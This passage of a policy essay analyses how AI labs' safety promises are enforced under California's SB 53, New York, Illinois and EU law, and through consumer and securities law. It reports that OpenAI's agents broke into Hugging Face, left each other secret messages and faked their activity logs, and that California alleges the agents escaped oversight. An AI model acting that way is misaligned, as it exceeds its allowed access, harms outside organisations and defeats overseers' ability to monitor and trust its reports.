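Even a promise in a framework can be hard to enforce if its wording is ambiguous. In the dispute over the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode accused OpenAI of blaming ambiguous criteria instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). If a court agreed that the criteria were ambiguous, OpenAI would have a good defence.

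The rules on redaction are stricter than most labs' own rules. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the original for five years, so the state's attorney general has time to ask for it.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as the required documents, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption would probably protect the "very low" rating in Anthropic's February risk report if nobody responsible for the report knew that the filters were off on the contractor platforms.

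### An incident below the threshold

Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. They have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official from the office, said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The break-in had seemed to be a clear case of a critical safety incident.

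Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how this could happen. The law lists four kinds of critical incident, three of which require that somebody has already suffered harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that OpenAI's models might meet parts of this definition. The risk of catastrophe seemed hardest to establish, because the attack had injured nobody and done limited financial damage.

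Better evidence of deception emerged after the hearing. According to Mission Local, the outside investigators' report of 26 August found that the models' agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is much closer to subverting a developer's monitoring than anything the public knew on 10 August. The office therefore had good reason to look again, though it could still have concluded that the risk of catastrophe was too remote. Whether the office did look again is unconfirmed.

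The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 extended to models still in training or evaluation when they might breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The legislative session had only a few days left, and it is unconfirmed whether any such change passed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator have since introduced a bill intended to slow AI development and manage its risks better, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

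Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Anyone can look for the public documents, but the incident reports are confidential. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. A total of zero could mean either that nothing serious happened or that companies failed to report it.

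### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the act requires frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's. The act therefore probably covers restricted programs to the same extent, and it also leaves promises made in blog posts voluntary. Its definition of a critical safety incident is the same as well, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either.

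The main differences are in enforcement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, an earlier summary, describes a 72-hour deadline for developers to report an incident and maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens can't sue. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, which may matter more than the higher fines. If its powers extend that far, the office could decide which figures a transparency report must contain, with no need for new legislation.

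Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and went further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins notes that the audits don't begin until January 2028. An auditor will be able to check whether a lab followed its published framework, which most outsiders can't do. Promises the lab made elsewhere may fall outside the audit.

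### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the provider is based. Its strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that sets out how to comply.

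Under the Code, a provider sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each such model by the time the model reaches the market. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Of the three laws' requirements, this comes closest to a compulsory follow-up report, but the updates go to officials. The public gets summaries only if publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the provider can leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

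A model offered only to selected partners can still be on the European market, because the EU AI Act's definition includes supplying a model for business use, even free of charge. The Act is more lenient towards purely internal models and generally exempts research and testing before release. But a provider must tell the Commission once it knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced, so officials may learn of the model well before the public does.

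Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. California's limit of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, though a developer could commit several violations.

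The Commission says it prefers private discussions with companies and treats formal powers as a fallback, so much of its enforcement may happen out of public view. It is unconfirmed whether the AI Office has yet used its formal powers against the provider of a general-purpose model.

The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay doesn't affect the powers over general-purpose models. The package also gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

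The Act doesn't make a promise in a blog post binding. If a lab promised figures on a pilot and never published them, the AI Office could still ask for any that are relevant to the lab's duties under the Act, but that wouldn't make them public.

### Could Washington override the states?

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't cancel a state law by itself, because that takes a federal statute or a court ruling. Congress had already rejected one proposed ban on state AI regulation, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

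Congress was still deadlocked in August 2026, The Next Web reported. It is unconfirmed whether any federal challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act has reached a court. Both laws let the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports in place of its own, so a national standard could replace the state rules on those reports without a legal dispute.

### Deceptive statements

Consumer protection law is much older and broader than these statutes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive or that anyone believed the statement. States have similar laws, which can apply to a blog post as easily as to an advertisement.

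State officials are already using these laws against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 on ten counts, including four for deceptive and unfair practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. In August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) demanded documents on the Hugging Face break-in under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* says the FTC was also reportedly investigating OpenAI and other developers by the autumn.

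California sued over the same break-in in November. In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. It is unconfirmed whether the state relies on SB 53 later in the document.

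The California case concerns what OpenAI said about its existing practices, which investigators can compare with its records. A missed report is harder to penalise, because a promise is usually deceptive only if the company didn't intend to keep it when it made the promise. A lab that sincerely promises a report and later drops the idea probably hasn't deceived anyone.

Anthropic's promise on Glasswing would make a poor test case. It set an exact deadline but only loosely defined what the report would contain, and Anthropic could cite its May update as evidence that it meant to report. Customers who relied on the promise are also hard to find. The partners had their own results, and people who used the partners' software didn't choose it because of the promise.

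xAI set itself a clearer target when it promised a revised safety framework within three months, and it missed that date by about three more. Few people can have subscribed to Grok because a new framework was coming, however, and xAI's eventual publication suggests that the promise was sincere.

The strongest evidence of reliance might come from OpenAI's gpt-oss contest. Participants did unpaid work in the hope of a prize, and some may have entered partly because OpenAI promised to turn the findings into a public dataset. But OpenAI set no date, so it could still say the dataset is on its way.

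### Selling shares

Securities law protects investors, who matter more now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. OpenAI filed in June, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026).

People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document, generally without proving that the company intended to mislead them or that they read it. The general rule against securities fraud also covers statements made elsewhere, including blog posts. Investors suing under that rule must show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that they relied on the statement and lost money.

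In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company doesn't break the general securities-fraud rule by failing to disclose something, unless the omission makes another of its statements misleading. A lab that misses a report and says nothing about it is therefore fairly safe under that rule, but it is at risk if it skips several and then tells investors that it "publishes the results of its restricted programs", provided that the claim matters to the value of its shares.

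Securities law may already have produced one disclosure sooner than a voluntary schedule would have. About three months before its next risk report was due, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. But METR had just published its own findings on the acceleration, so Anthropic might have said something soon anyway.

### The case against compulsion

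The most serious objection is that a detailed report on a hacking model could guide attackers to unfixed flaws, and that a government office collecting such reports becomes a target itself. Confidential filing deals with the first risk. California must also limit access to reports on internal use to staff who need them, which reduces the second risk but doesn't remove it.

Confidential filing, however, requires the public to trust the government instead of the lab, and it can keep information from other officials who need it. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use reports even though the federal government is better equipped to handle national security. A reasonable compromise would be to file the details confidentially and publish totals, such as the number of flaws that a program's partners have fixed.

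Critics also fear that companies will write longer documents without telling readers more. This concern is reasonable for SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis acknowledges that the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, so a developer could comply with a few pages of generalities.

Supporters mostly accept this weakness and defend the law as a first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues want governments to check companies' claims, and write that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Illinois's audits and New York's rule-making powers are two practical ways to do this,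 but both will need skilled staff, who are scarce.

A third objection is that labs will promise less. SB 53 fines a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a careful lawyer would advise the company to delete any commitment the law doesn't require. The duty to publish and justify material changes makes such deletions visible but doesn't prevent them, and it doesn't help when a lab never makes the promise.

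The best reply is to set a minimum reporting requirement that applies to everyone. Arnold and Llerena make this argument about risk assessments, because a company that must report only the assessments it chooses to carry out has a reason to carry out fewer. The same reasoning applies to restricted programs, so a legislature could require every large developer to publish a few basic figures six months after it gives outside organisations access to a new model, whether or not it had promised to. Companies would then gain little by not promising a report at launch.

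Requiring reports by law could also make it less risky for labs to be candid. OpenAI's August report described warnings that its staff had missed, and missed warnings are now part of California's case against it, which other labs will have noticed. While detailed reports remain voluntary, the company that publishes the most gives its critics and prosecutors the most material. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit some information as anonymised totals, so that they don't suffer for finding problems. Those totals would help officials understand the industry, but they couldn't show whether a particular lab had kept its promises.
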